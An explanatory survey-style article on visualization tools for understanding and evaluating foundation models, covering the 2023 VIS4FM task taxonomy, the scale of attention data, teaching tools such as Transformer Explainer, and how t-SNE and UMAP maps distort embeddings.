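# Visualization for Foundation Models: Understanding, Refining and Evaluating Large Pretrained Models with Visual Tools

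## What the field covers and why it exists

Visualization for foundation models, or VIS4FM, is a research area in which people build interactive visual tools for understanding, refining or evaluating large pretrained models. The name comes from a 2023 survey, *Foundation Models Meet Visualizations*, by Yang, Liu and colleagues. Many people who do this work belong to other communities, mainly interpretability research and human-computer interaction, and do not use the name.

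A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, usually by self-supervision, and then adapted to many tasks. In self-supervision, the training signal comes from the data itself. A GPT model, for example, learns by predicting the next word of existing text, so nobody has to label the text. BERT and the GPT series handle language, while CLIP connects images with text. Such models typically have from hundreds of millions to trillions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

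Yang and colleagues divide the making of a foundation model into two phases. In the training phase, the model acquires general knowledge from very large, mixed datasets. In the adaptation phase, someone fits it to a purpose by training it further on task-specific data (fine-tuning), writing suitable instructions (prompting) or steering it with people's judgments of its answers. Few organizations can afford the first phase but many carry out the second, which partly explains why the field's users are so varied.

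### Basic terms

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim et al., 2024) describes step by step. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the paper's example, "Data visualization empowers" becomes four tokens, because the last word splits into "em" and "powers". Each token then gets an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and similar tokens tend to have similar embeddings. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers (called blocks in the paper), each of which updates them. Activations are the numbers the model computes along the way. They change with every input, whereas the parameters stay fixed once training ends. An attention head is a component inside a layer that sets how much each token draws on the others. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability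 to every possible next token, adds one of them to the text, and repeats the process.

Each of these steps can be understood on its own, but there are too many results to read through. GPT-2 Small, a modest model from 2019, has twelve layers with twelve heads each, so even one sentence produces 144 tables of attention weights, and a person reading them as numbers would learn very little.

The usual response is visual analytics, which combines computation with linked interactive views so that a person can form and test hypotheses. Unlike on a page of separate charts, a selection in one view changes what the others show. For example, a developer might notice a cluster of wrong answers in a scatterplot and select it. A second view then lists the inputs behind those points, and most of them turn out to be long. The developer filters the whole test set by length to check whether errors are more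 common on long inputs.

### The 2023 survey and its twelve tasks

Yang and colleagues divide work that combines visualization and foundation models into two directions. VIS4FM applies visualization to the models, while FM4VIS uses the models to make or read visualizations, for instance to write a chart's title or turn a question about a table into a graph. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (Brossier, 2026) surveys 48 papers, almost all of which belong to FM4VIS. The organizers of the Visualization Meets AI Workshop, held at the PacificVis conference in April 2026, make the same division for AI as a whole and call the two directions VIS4AI and AI4VIS.

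The survey divides VIS4FM into four processes, which run from the model's data to its evaluation and contain twelve tasks. The last column gives the number of example systems Yang and colleagues list for each.

| Process | Task | What a visual tool helps with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data curation | Data generation | creating or enlarging datasets | 1 |
| | Data integration | merging data from several sources | 0 |
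| | Data selection | picking representative samples | 0 |
| | Data correction | repairing wrong labels and misleading patterns | 6 |
| Training diagnosis | Model explanation | working out how the model operates | 4 |
| | Performance diagnosis | finding why it does badly | 2 |
| | Efficiency diagnosis | finding what slows training or wastes resources | 1 |
| Adaptation steering | Model fine-tuning | seeing what further training has taught the model | 2 |
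| | Prompt engineering | building effective prompts | 5 |
| | Alignment via human feedback | steering outputs toward people's preferences | 1 |
| Model evaluation | Quantitative evaluation | presenting scores | 3 |
| | Qualitative evaluation | adding human judgment where no clear metric exists | 1 |

That makes 26 entries, and the companion table for FM4VIS also has 26, across nine tasks. Yang and colleagues present the entries as typical examples, so the counts show only roughly where people had been working by 2023.

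Even so, the distribution is odd. The largest group, data correction, consists of six tools built for traditional deep learning models, which Yang and colleagues include because they expect the methods to transfer readily to the data used in adaptation. Without those six, data curation, the first of the four processes, has only one system. The two empty rows are for merging the sources of a training corpus and deciding what to keep, which every developer of a foundation model has to do. Yang and colleagues give two reasons why visual tools for selection are hard to build. The data do not fit in memory, so a display must work from samples and still respond quickly when the user zooms in. Also, most of the material is unannotated text and images from websites, so there is no ready-made measure of quality to plot.

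Prompt engineering is at the other extreme, with five entries. A prompt tool needs only a way to run the model and compare results, without access to its parameters or training data. This makes such tools easier to build, which probably explains much of the activity. The categories are also looser than the table suggests. The only example under alignment is TaleBrush, in which a writer sketches a line for a character's rising and falling fortune and a language model writes a story to match. TaleBrush steers the model's outputs toward what one person wants but doesn't change the model, which differs considerably from what AI developers usually mean by alignment.

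### Four needs

In their survey, Yang and colleagues justify VIS4FM by the need for transparency, explainability, fairness and robustness. They name the four in one sentence without defining them, and the first two overlap in ordinary use. A workable distinction is that transparency concerns the model as a whole, including what went into it, while explainability concerns a particular output.

On that reading, an auditor who catches a chatbot repeating a false claim and asks "Which training documents did this come from?" is asking for transparency. A view that shows the answer beside a ranked list of training passages could help. LLM Attributor, one of the tools that Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) review in *Interpretation Meets Safety*, traces outputs to training data to find the source of such errors. This is difficult partly for legal and commercial reasons, since companies keep much of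 their training data private. It is also technically difficult because the simplest methods rank passages by their similarity to the output, and as Lee and colleagues point out, similarity does not establish that a passage caused the output.

Explainability starts from a specific case, such as a developer wanting to know which part of a harmless request caused a model to refuse it. A tool can help by generating counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the same input. It removes or replaces phrases, runs the model on each version, and shows the developer which changes turn the refusal into an answer. Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues presented work of this kind in *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (2025) at IEEE VIS, the main annual conference on visualization.

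To assess fairness, an auditor might check whether a model gives the same assessment to two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. One pair proves little, so a useful view shows many pairs at once, with each group's score distribution side by side, and lets the auditor inspect the widest gaps. Yang and colleagues devote most of their passage on fairness to whether explanations suit people with different languages, beliefs and norms, and whether they could harm vulnerable groups. These concerns are reasonable, but they offer little help to an auditor looking for discrimination in a model's decisions.

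Robustness, the easiest of the four to picture, is whether a model still answers correctly when a question contains a typing error or a photograph is blurred. Yang and colleagues suggest two displays. In one, the user changes an input in many small ways and compares the responses. The other searches the inputs that a deployed model has already received for pairs that are nearly alike but produced very different outputs. VisMoDAl, a system for vision-language models in the IEEE VIS programme (*VIS Full Papers*, 2025), deals with robustness to damaged inputs.

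### Who the users are

Model developers can change both the model's parameters and its training data. A visualization is useful to them if it helps them make a decision, such as which data to add or which of several fine-tuned versions to keep. Most of the systems Yang and colleagues describe are for developers.

Interpretability researchers want to know how a model computes its outputs, even if that doesn't lead to a repair, and they will accept dense displays to find out. *DECODE* (2026), a system for checking machine-written explanations of a model's parts, includes a short history of the tools for this group. Early tools displayed the hidden states of older networks and the attention patterns of newer networks. Recent tools let the user search for a concept and then inspect the internal units that seem to respond to it. Cho and colleagues note that using such tools often requires a deep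 background in machine learning.

An auditor usually works outside the company and may see only a model's inputs and outputs. Other people must be able to check the auditor's findings, so a record of what was tried matters as much as the visualization. Regulation adds to the demand. *Visualizing Large Language Models*, a brief 2024 survey by Braşoveanu, Scharl and colleagues, lists risk assessment, data governance policies and extensive documentation among the European requirements for those who publish new models.

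Application builders work with a model that somebody else trained. They can rewrite the prompt or switch to another model, and so they mostly need to compare outputs on cases that resemble their own. Palani and Setlur, in *Lexara*, interviewed 22 developers and 16 end-users of systems that answer questions about data with charts and text. They found existing evaluation methods wanting: these required programming, overlooked the complexity of real use and lacked interpretable metrics for answers that mix the two formats. (The products in question are FM4VIS and the evaluation toolkit is VIS4FM, one of the places where the two directions meet.)

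A display that suits one of these groups can be useless to another, and few studies examine the differences. Lee and colleagues conclude that too little research addresses how to present interpretations to people who make safety-critical decisions, and call for designs that fit particular stakeholders.

### Tools for learners

Learners are trying to gain a sound understanding of how a model works, not to repair or evaluate one. A tool for them has to leave out most of the detail, at least at first.

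Transformer Explainer, built by Cho and colleagues, runs GPT-2 live in the web browser. Learners type a sentence and follow its tokens across the screen to the probabilities for the next token. They can click on a component to see the arithmetic inside it without losing the overview. A slider controls temperature, which people often describe as the model's "creativity", and learners can see that it only sharpens or flattens the probability distribution. More than 490,000 people have used the tool.

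Cho and colleagues also tested the tool, which is less common. They gave each of 90 non-experts one of three resources on the same material: the tool, a blog post or a video series. On a closed-book quiz of seven questions, the tool's users got 73.3 percent right on average, significantly more than either other group (p = 0.021 in both comparisons). The video group rated their own understanding about as highly as the tool's users did but scored as low as the blog's readers. Cho and colleagues suspect that a smooth narrative gave the viewers an illusion of understanding. The result supports a modest claim about short-term learning, because each group had only about thirty people, the statistical tests were one-sided and the quiz came straight after the lesson. Three instructors helped to set the learning objectives and review the quiz, and two of them are co-authors.

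*AnimatedLLM* (Kasner and Dušek, 2026) is designed for a less technical audience. The web application plays back recorded runs of five open models on preselected prompts, so it needs no live model, but learners cannot enter a new sentence. Its four animations show text generation and training, each in a simple and a detailed version, and it is available in five languages. The evidence for it is informal. High-school students at Czech outreach events responded well, but nobody measured what they had learned. Kasner and Dušek place Transformer Explainer among the tools for researchers or more knowledgeable audiences, although Cho and colleagues designed it for non-experts. Both descriptions can be fair, because learners range from teenagers at an open day to programmers who have never studied neural networks.

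Newer teaching tools are starting to cover topics once left to specialists. *PatchLens* (2026) adapts techniques from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, for non-experts. *MoEXViz* (2026) explains mixture-of-experts models, which, unlike GPT-2, send each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. Every number it displays comes from a real run of the model, and users can select a part of the diagram to see the equation and values that produced it.

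### Where later surveys put the boundary

Later surveys define the field differently, and no two of them cover the same ground. Braşoveanu and colleagues limit it to papers on large language models, published from 2020 onward, that present a visualization system or method in its own right. They also widen it by making causality one of their five domains and by including programs that generate charts from written requests under explainable AI, on the grounds that each recommended chart comes with a reason for the choice. Yang and colleagues would classify those programs as FM4VIS.

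Lee and colleagues start from safety and sort nearly 70 works by the stage of the model's operation that an interpretation method examines: training, input tokens, internal computation during a run, or the model's own written reasoning. The last part of their scheme covers the visual tools practitioners use to apply these methods, grouped by whether they show training data, tokens, internal vectors or neurons. The survey covers only generative language models and four dangers: hallucination, jailbreaks and other harmful output, bias, and leaks of private data. It leaves out robustness to unfamiliar inputs, which is one of the four needs that Yang and colleagues name. It also has no category for merging or selecting training data, the two empty rows of 2023.

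The broadest of the later surveys, *Visualization of Machine Learning Models through Their Spatial and Temporal Listeners* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), covers machine learning models in general, not only foundation models. It classifies papers by the part of the model that the visualized data come from, such as its inputs, structure, parameters, temporary internal states or outputs. It covers 128 papers published between 2010 and 2024 at IEEE VIS and its former visual analytics track, and 93.8 percent of them visualize outputs. Fewer papers visualize structure and internal states. These papers attract more citations per year than their number would suggest, but Wu and colleagues see such work declining in recent years.

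That decline is hard to interpret. Language models did much of the sorting, using captions and surrounding text. The procedure kept at most three figures per paper, and priority went to those that gave an overview, reported performance or showed a mechanism, so some of the emphasis on performance may come from the selection. More important, the corpus covers only one conference. It leaves out work on the internals of language models that interpretability researchers publish elsewhere, including the interactive articles from the AI company Anthropic that Cho and colleagues cite. The decline could reflect a shift in who studies mechanisms as easily as a loss of interest in them.

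The workshops at IEEE VIS 2026, held in Boston in November, mostly keep the two directions separate. VISxAI, in its ninth year, invites interactive articles that explain machine-learning concepts. VISxGenAI, in its second year, is mainly about AI agents that produce and interpret visualizations, and its organizers ask whether displays designed for human analysts suit agents at all. A third workshop, VAxAutoSci, doesn't fit neatly into either direction. It covers laboratories in which AI agents design and run experiments, and the visual tools scientists could use to oversee them.

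## From model to picture, and what changes with foundation models

Visualizing a model starts with choosing what to record. A developer can log the model's answers, its parameters or the activations inside one layer, and each log leads to a different picture. Wu and colleagues base the framework for their literature survey on this choice. In the first stage, software attached to the model captures signals and computes measurements from them. In the second, those measurements are ordinary data, so the usual methods for drawing and exploring data apply.

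Wu and colleagues call the recording points listeners. A listener can capture the input data, the training configuration, the model's structure, its learnable parameters, its transient state (the activations of a single run), its output, or how any of these change over time. Most listeners are passive and leave the model undisturbed. An active listener intervenes, for example by covering part of a photograph to see whether the prediction changes.

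### A classical model, step by step

An image classifier is a good first example because every step works. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, contains 60,000 color images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including auto, truck, cat and dog. Developers usually train on 50,000 of them and test on the other 10,000, a thousand from each class.

The developer runs the trained classifier on the test images and stores each image's true class and predicted class. A program counts how often each pair of classes occurs. The counts fill a 10-by-10 grid called a confusion matrix, with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. In an invented example, the model labels 880 of the 1,000 autos correctly and labels 75 as trucks. The 880 goes on the diagonal, which holds the correct predictions, and the 75 goes in the auto row under "truck". The model's recall for autos, the share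 of real autos that it labels correctly, is 88 percent. If the truck column adds up to 1,050 images and 900 of them really are trucks, the model's precision for trucks is about 86 percent. Overall accuracy is the sum of the diagonal divided by the 10,000 test images.

The next step is to organize the counts, here as a table with 100 rows, each holding two class names and a number. They could also form a network of ten classes, with an arrow for each common mistake. This choice determines which charts are possible.

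Before drawing the matrix, the developer might divide each row by its total so that classes of different sizes can be compared, or blank out the diagonal, whose large values would otherwise make all the errors look equally pale. Wu and colleagues distinguish these transformations, which only prepare numbers for display, from measurement, which computes something about the model. The result is a heatmap, a grid in which darker cells represent higher counts.

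Exploration begins when the developer selects a dark cell. *InstanceFlow* (2020), which presents a web tool for this kind of analysis, describes a user who trains a simple network on CIFAR-10 and notices that it often confuses autos with trucks. The user hides the other eight classes and sorts the remaining images by how often the model misclassified them. Some are autos that the model labeled correctly early in training but later consistently labeled as trucks. The paper attributes this to the network having learned features that suit modern cars better than bulky antique ones. The user could test this explanation by adding antique cars to the training set and retraining, which would complete the loop from the display back to the model.

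*ConfusionFlow* (Hinterreiter, Ruch and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three levels of detail in such work: one score for the whole test set, scores for each class, and results for single inputs. The confusion matrix belongs to the class level, and the ConfusionFlow tool extends it to show how class errors change during training. The paper also describes Google's What-If Tool, which lets users make hypothetical changes to a dataset and compare the model's behavior before and after. By 2018 there was enough work of this kind for Hohman and colleagues to publish a survey of visual analytics for deep learning, organized by why, who, what, when, where and how.

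### Where the steps fail

The confusion matrix needs a fixed list of possible answers, and a language model has none. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from Swiss research institutions, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters. According to *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on its successor, this first version has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, which allows more than 10¹⁰² possible twenty-token answers. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even the sensible ones do not fit into a fixed set of columns. A classifier's mistake is easy to name, such as "auto taken for truck", but an essay can be partly wrong, off the subject or dull, and somebody has to decide which of these to count. For questions without a definitive answer, Yang and colleagues suggest that a tool summarize the frequent patterns in the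 model's answers and leave people to judge quality.

A foundation model also performs many tasks. Xu and colleagues evaluate Apertus 1.5 separately on translation, images, audio, long documents, tool use and other tasks. It is the best fully open multimodal model at document understanding and at long-form and lower-resource speech recognition, but specialized models still transcribe English better. No single matrix can hold such results, and an average over all the tests would depend on how many of each kind the developers ran.

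The training data are a different problem because there are too many for anyone to look through. All 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would fit on eight 4K screens at full resolution. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus model learned from 15 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 95,000 years to read at five tokens a second without a break. Apertus's training data are public, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that developers who release only a model's weights, its trained parameters, often reveal little about the training data beyond the token count. A user who suspects a gap in those data, like the missing antique cars, cannot check for it.

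The weights are often closed as well. Xu and colleagues note that the most capable language models are accessible only through proprietary interfaces. *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models* (2016) separates white-box views, which show a model's structure, from black-box views, which show only how outputs relate to inputs. Outsiders studying a closed model can use only black-box views. They can still use active listeners, by changing a prompt and comparing the answers, but they cannot record the model's activations.

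A trained classifier normally gives the same image the same label every time, but a language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so one logged answer is only one of many it could have given. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who use language models for open-ended tasks. One complained that an output from one model could just as well have come from another, which makes single comparisons useless. Collecting more answers helps only if their variation can be measured, and text has no agreed unit of variation. Another participant asked for stories about a boy and his pet and got many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. Whether those stories count as similar depends on what the user wants from them.

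Finally, anyone can check a confusion matrix by recounting its cells, but many explanations of foundation models are text written by another model, and that text has errors of its own. *DECODE* addresses this problem.

### The scale of one prompt

Even with full access to a model, the amount of data to visualize is a problem. The largest Apertus model has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, or 5,120 heads. Each head gives every token one weight for itself and one for each token before it, so a prompt of n tokens has 1 + 2 + ... + n = n(n + 1)/2 weights per head. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, roughly a page and a half of English, that is 500,500 weights per head, or about 2.6 billion across all heads.

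At one weight per pixel, these attention weights would fill more than 300 screens at 4K resolution, and they come only from reading one prompt. The embeddings add another 655 million numbers, because each of the 1,000 tokens is represented by 8,192 numbers after each of the 80 layers. The number of attention weights grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length. Apertus 1.5 keeps the same architecture and accepts up to 262,144 tokens. A prompt of that length would produce about 34 billion weights per head and 176 trillion in total.

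### Aggregating, sampling and searching

Tool builders usually respond by combining the numbers, showing a few of them, or starting from a question and retrieving only what is relevant to it, and many tools do all three.

Aggregation replaces many values with one. The simplest form is an average, which can hide what the user hoped to find. If one head in a layer of 64 gives a token a weight of 0.9 and the others give it almost nothing, the average for the layer is about 0.014, and the cell looks empty.

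Aggregating text can lead readers to see sentences the model never produced. Reif and colleagues built GROVE, a tool that merges many answers to a prompt into one graph. Each answer is a path through the graph, and words that match or have similar meanings share a node. If one answer is "Ada was a botanist" and another is "Elara was a pilot", they share the words "was a", so a reader can also trace "Ada was a pilot". To reduce this risk, GROVE draws each real answer as its own continuous line and keeps the original texts in a list linked to the graph.

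Reif and colleagues then compared the graph with a plain list of answers in three crowdsourced experiments. When participants judged which of two sets was more diverse, their accuracy was 12 percentage points higher with the graph than with the list. Accuracy with the graph was about 6 points lower on questions about the content of a single set of twenty answers, and 10 points lower on questions about specific differences between two prompts. The first result needs some caution because the researchers counted the set generated at the higher temperature as the more diverse one, and the two temperatures differed by only 0.1. Even so, the pattern is what one would expect from aggregation, which made the overall spread easier to judge and the details harder to find. Most participants liked the idea of having both views together.

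Sampling keeps the details but leaves out most of the cases. The researchers Reif and colleagues interviewed often looked at five to ten answers to get a feel for a prompt. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a hundred tries, a set of ten independent answers will contain no dangerous ones about 90 percent of the time. The user would need about 300 answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Reading that many is possible for one prompt but not for every version of a prompt under development. Likewise, a random sample of training data gives a fair idea of the common material but almost none of the rare material.

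Ben Shneiderman's classic advice for visualization tools was "overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". Starting with a question reverses that order. With 5,120 attention heads there may be no useful overview, so the user asks something specific, such as which heads connect a pronoun to the noun it stands for. The tool scores every head on that question and displays the top ten.

Ranking heads is often the only practical way to start, but some heads will rank highest even if none does what the user is looking for. If each head has a 1 percent chance of passing a test by luck, about 51 of the 5,120 will pass. The user therefore needs a comparison, such as the same ranking on scrambled text. A search also misses patterns the user didn't think to look for. In the CIFAR-10 scenario, the user found the antique cars without looking for them because all the misclassified images were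 there to browse.

### What researchers have chosen to draw

Wu and colleagues also used their framework to count what published tools display. Of 1,052 papers from 2010 to 2024, they kept the 514 that had "model", "learning", "analytics" or "analysis" in the title, abstract or keywords. They classified 68 papers by hand and gave these as examples to two language models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and ChatGPT-5.1, which classified the others. They kept only the 136 papers that both models accepted. The researchers coded the figures of 46 papers by hand and used language-model software to code the rest. Eight of these 136 papers had no relevant figure, so the final set has 128 papers and 331 figures.

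The coding was good but far from perfect. In tests on hand-labeled papers, the two-model screening had a reported precision of 0.939, but the published counts behind that number cannot all be right. One model is listed as missing three relevant papers and the other as missing four, so requiring both to agree must miss at least four, yet the paper lists only two. In selecting figures, the software found 73 of 105 relevant ones and wrongly added five. For the labels, Wu and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 when there are no errors. The scores were 0.848 for the listener, 0.743 for data type, 0.753 for chart type (55 of 73 labels correct) and 0.808 for purpose.

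| What was coded | Label | Share of 128 papers | Paths out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener | Output results | 93.8% | 527 |
| | Input data | 58.6% | not stated |
| Data type | Nominal (categories) | 78.9% | 329 |
| | Multi-dimensional quantities | 72.7% | 304 |
| Chart type | Statistical chart | 68.8% | 487 |
| | Node-link diagram | not stated | 103 |
| | Heatmap | not stated | 94 |
| Purpose | Performance evaluation | 69.5% | 533 |
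| | Relation of input to output | not stated | 235 |

A path joins one label from each of the four steps. A figure with two listeners and one label for everything else produces two paths, so figures with several labels at a step count for more in the last column. Both columns show the same pattern. The typical figure resembles a confusion matrix in that it treats a model's outputs as categories or numbers and charts how well the model did.

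Two hand-coded surveys support this. *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues, 2026) examined 184 IEEE VIS papers from 2016 to 2025 and found common statistical charts in 69 percent, almost exactly the share that Wu and colleagues report. The two sets of papers overlap, so the agreement is more a check on the coding than independent evidence. Among 118 systems for steering model development, Xing and colleagues found that 95 visualized data from evaluation, 33 visualized data preparation and 27 visualized training.

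The other survey, *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning* (Wang, Liu and Zhang, 2023), reviews 143 papers from six conferences and journals. Wang, Liu and Zhang first tried to sort the papers by whether they showed input, intermediate or output data. They dropped this scheme because nearly every paper covered inputs and outputs, so only the use of intermediate data distinguished one paper from another.

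Papers on mechanisms account for a larger share of citations than of papers once Wu and colleagues adjust for age. They divide a paper's citations by the number of calendar years from its publication through 2026, so a 2020 paper with 70 citations scores 10. The result suggests that papers on mechanisms are influential, although in a set of 128 papers, a few famous systems could account for much of it.

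The evidence is weaker for the decline in such work that followed its rise after 2017. The screening found only 11 to 16 papers a year after 2016, so a single paper can move a yearly share by six to nine percentage points. If the decline is real, Xing and colleagues offer a possible reason. In their approximate timeline, systems that only explain a model peaked between 2019 and 2021, then declined relative to systems that also let users change something, such as a label or a prompt.

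Neither study covers much that is specific to foundation models. Wu and colleagues' corpus ends in 2024, and only 19.6 percent of the papers in the newer survey by Xing and colleagues deal with large language models or other transformers. Even the recent prompting tools in that survey mostly give the user a text box and an output panel, with almost nothing to show why a prompt worked or failed.

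## Maps of training data and embeddings

A developer can rarely read a whole dataset, so many tools draw it as a map, a scatterplot with one point per text or image in which similar items should lie close together. Unlike a confusion matrix, a map needs neither labels nor a fixed list of answers, so it works for web text as well as for labelled photographs. Researchers draw the same kind of map from a model's internal vectors. However, the calculation that positions the points has to distort the data, and the finished map doesn't show where the distortions are.

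### How a tool builds a map

Embedding Atlas, an open-source tool from Apple, is typical. In *Embedding Atlas*, Ren, Hohman and colleagues (2025) describe a fictional analyst, Robin, who loads a file of 196,630 wine reviews into the tool. An embedding model turns each review into a long list of numbers, and a projection method, UMAP by default, uses the list to place the review on a two-dimensional map. The tool then finds dense areas of points, treats them as clusters and labels them.

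Next to the map, the tool draws a chart for each remaining column, such as country, price and score, and links all the views. If Robin selects the United States, France and Italy in the country chart, the map highlights the 140,732 reviews from those countries. She can also search the text or find the nearest neighbors of any point. In the example, she selects wines with high scores and low prices, notices that many are French, and exports the selection as a new file.

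The tool runs the projection first and then looks for clusters among the points on the map, so any error in the projection carries over into the labels.

### The t-SNE and UMAP objectives

The two most common projection methods are t-SNE, published in 2008, and UMAP, published in 2018. t-SNE first converts distances into probabilities. If dᵢⱼ is the distance between the embeddings of items i and j, the probability that i would pick j as its neighbor is

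p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²), summed over all k other than i.

The width σᵢ differs from item to item. The user chooses a "perplexity", roughly the number of neighbors each item should have, and the program widens or narrows σᵢ until item i has about that many. It then combines the two conditional probabilities for each pair into pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of items.

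For the plane, t-SNE uses a different curve. If Dᵢⱼ is the distance between two points on the map, then

qᵢⱼ = (1 + Dᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + Dₖₗ²)⁻¹, summed over all pairs of different points.

The program moves the points to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ), which is zero when they match exactly.

This loss penalizes a map much more for separating close neighbors than for placing distant points side by side. A pair of close neighbors with p = 0.01 that the map places too far apart, at q = 0.001, adds 0.01 × ln 10, or 0.023. If instead p = 0.001 and q = 0.01, the pair's own term is slightly negative. That error is penalized only indirectly, because all the q values must add up to 1, so overstating one pair understates others.

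The second curve also stretches gaps. If σᵢ is 1 and the normalizing sums are left out, two items at distance 1 have a similarity of 0.61, which corresponds to a distance of 0.8 on the map. Two items at distance 3 have a similarity of 0.011, which corresponds to a map distance of 9.4, so tripling the original distance makes the map distance almost twelve times as large.

UMAP links each item to its nearest neighbors in a graph, giving each link a weight w between 0 and 1. It then computes a corresponding weight v for each pair from their positions on the map, and moves the points to reduce the cross-entropy between w and v. Each pair contributes w log(w/v) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − v)), apart from a constant. The first term pulls neighbors together and the second pushes other pairs apart. UMAP can adjust a few pairs at a time because the weights don't have to add up to 1 over the whole dataset,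 which helps with large collections.

### Why every map distorts

Some distortion is unavoidable with any method. Take four items, A, B, C and D, each at distance 1 from the other three. A, B and C fit in a plane as the corners of an equilateral triangle. Only two spots in the plane are at distance 1 from both A and B. C occupies one, and if D goes in the other, it is 1.73 from C. Five of the six distances are then right and the sixth is 73 percent too long, so a reader would wrongly conclude that C and D are the least alike. Placing the items at the corners of a square with sides of 1 spreads the error over the two diagonals, which are each 41 percent too long.

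The four items fit perfectly in three dimensions, as the corners of a tetrahedron. In general, m dimensions can hold at most m + 1 equidistant points, so an embedding with 4,096 dimensions can hold 4,097, while a plane can hold only three. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025), by Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, cites a broader result that any method that draws data in a fixed number of dimensions will misrepresent the neighborhoods of almost all possible inputs. Real collections are probably far more regular than most possible inputs, which would explain why maps of them are still often useful.

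### What a reader can trust

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026, first posted in 2025) divide the uses of such maps into seven tasks in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*. They used earlier benchmarks, user studies and case studies to judge which methods suit each task.

| What the reader wants to know | Do t-SNE and UMAP suit it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which items are neighbors | Yes | Both methods aim to preserve this |
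| Which items are outliers | Yes | Non-neighbors land apart |
| Which clusters exist | Yes | Neighbors form visible groups |
| How different two items are | No | Longer distances are unreliable |
| How separate labeled classes are | No | Mixing is visible, but gaps are exaggerated |
| How different two clusters are | No | The distance between clusters has little meaning |
| How varied a cluster is | No | Density on the map does not match density in the data |

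For the four unsuitable tasks, Jeon and colleagues recommend two older methods as a rule of thumb. Principal component analysis (PCA) plots the data along the two directions in which they vary most, and multidimensional scaling (MDS) positions the points so that the distances between all pairs match the original distances as closely as possible.

The last row matters most for training data. Since t-SNE adjusts σᵢ until every item has about the same number of neighbors, a tight cluster of near-duplicates and a loose cluster of varied essays can appear the same size, and a curator looking for repetition could easily miss it. A blank area between recipes and medical advice also doesn't show that the dataset lacks texts on nutrition, because t-SNE opens gaps wherever it separates non-neighbors.

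Even the third row needs caution. In Jeon and colleagues' comparison of methods, people find clusters more accurately with t-SNE and UMAP than with the alternatives. But according to work that Bergam and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, the presence or absence of clusters on a map doesn't prove their presence or absence in the data. Earlier proofs that t-SNE recovers structure hold only under certain conditions, as *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (2023) points out.

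Rerunning the projection is a useful but insufficient check. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that on some datasets the clusters and outliers change from run to run, while on others the map is extremely stable even though it is fitting noise. The paper describes a genome project that was criticized for a UMAP plot colored by self-reported race. The plot showed well-defined clusters that were an artifact of the method, with no warning to readers.

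Such mistakes seem to be common. Of the 136 visual analytics papers that Jeon and colleagues reviewed, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP, and 44 percent of the 136 gave no reason for their choice of method. The earlier review, *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, found t-SNE or similar projections in 16 papers (30.8 percent of its set) and only two papers that seemed to acknowledge the limitations. This reliance on t-SNE and UMAP may be particular to visual analytics, since *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use PCA and similar linear methods much more often.

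Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 practitioners. Eight had tuned the settings by hand to get a readable or attractive map, and three used UMAP because they felt reviewers might criticize a less familiar method. These interviews convincingly explain why the habit persists. The count of misuses is weaker evidence of harm, because it includes any paper whose method didn't suit its task, whether or not its conclusions were wrong. By the same standard, about half of the papers using PCA or MDS misused them too.

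### Checks and alternatives

The most direct remedy is to show the error on the map. For each item, a program can list the ten nearest neighbors in the original embedding and the ten nearest on the map, then color the point by how many appear on both lists. If only three do, it is risky to interpret even the local neighborhoods in that part of the map. *t-viSNE* (Chatzimparmpas, 2020) presents an interactive tool built on this idea. It shows how well a t-SNE map preserves distances and neighborhoods, how dense the original data is around each point, and how much each point contributes to the remaining t-SNE loss.

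*Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (Liu, Ma and Zhong, 2024) extends the map from the given items to every possible input by working out where a new item would land if it were added. An analyst can then look for breaks, where a tiny change in the input makes its point on the map jump. The ensemble paper proposes drawing the disagreement between repeated runs, but this doesn't help when all the runs fit the same noise.

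Among other projections, densMAP preserves the density of clusters, and UMATO and TriMap preserve long distances better than UMAP does. PCA becomes less faithful when the data are far from normally distributed, and the running time of MDS grows with the square of the number of items. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) advises treating conclusions drawn from a map as hypotheses to test by experiment, which is sound advice for any of these methods. With training data, an easy first test is to open the items and read them.

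### Repetition in generated data

Even a faithful projection depends on how the embedding measures similarity. *Visualizing Linguistic Diversity of Text Datasets Synthesized by Large Language Models* (Reif, Kahng and Petridis, 2023) describes this limitation in datasets that a language model had expanded from a few examples. Such datasets tend to repeat the grammar of the examples. "Music that sounds like nature" and "music that feels like summer" have the same construction but different meanings. Because an embedding mixes meaning with grammar, it is a poor guide to that kind of repetition.

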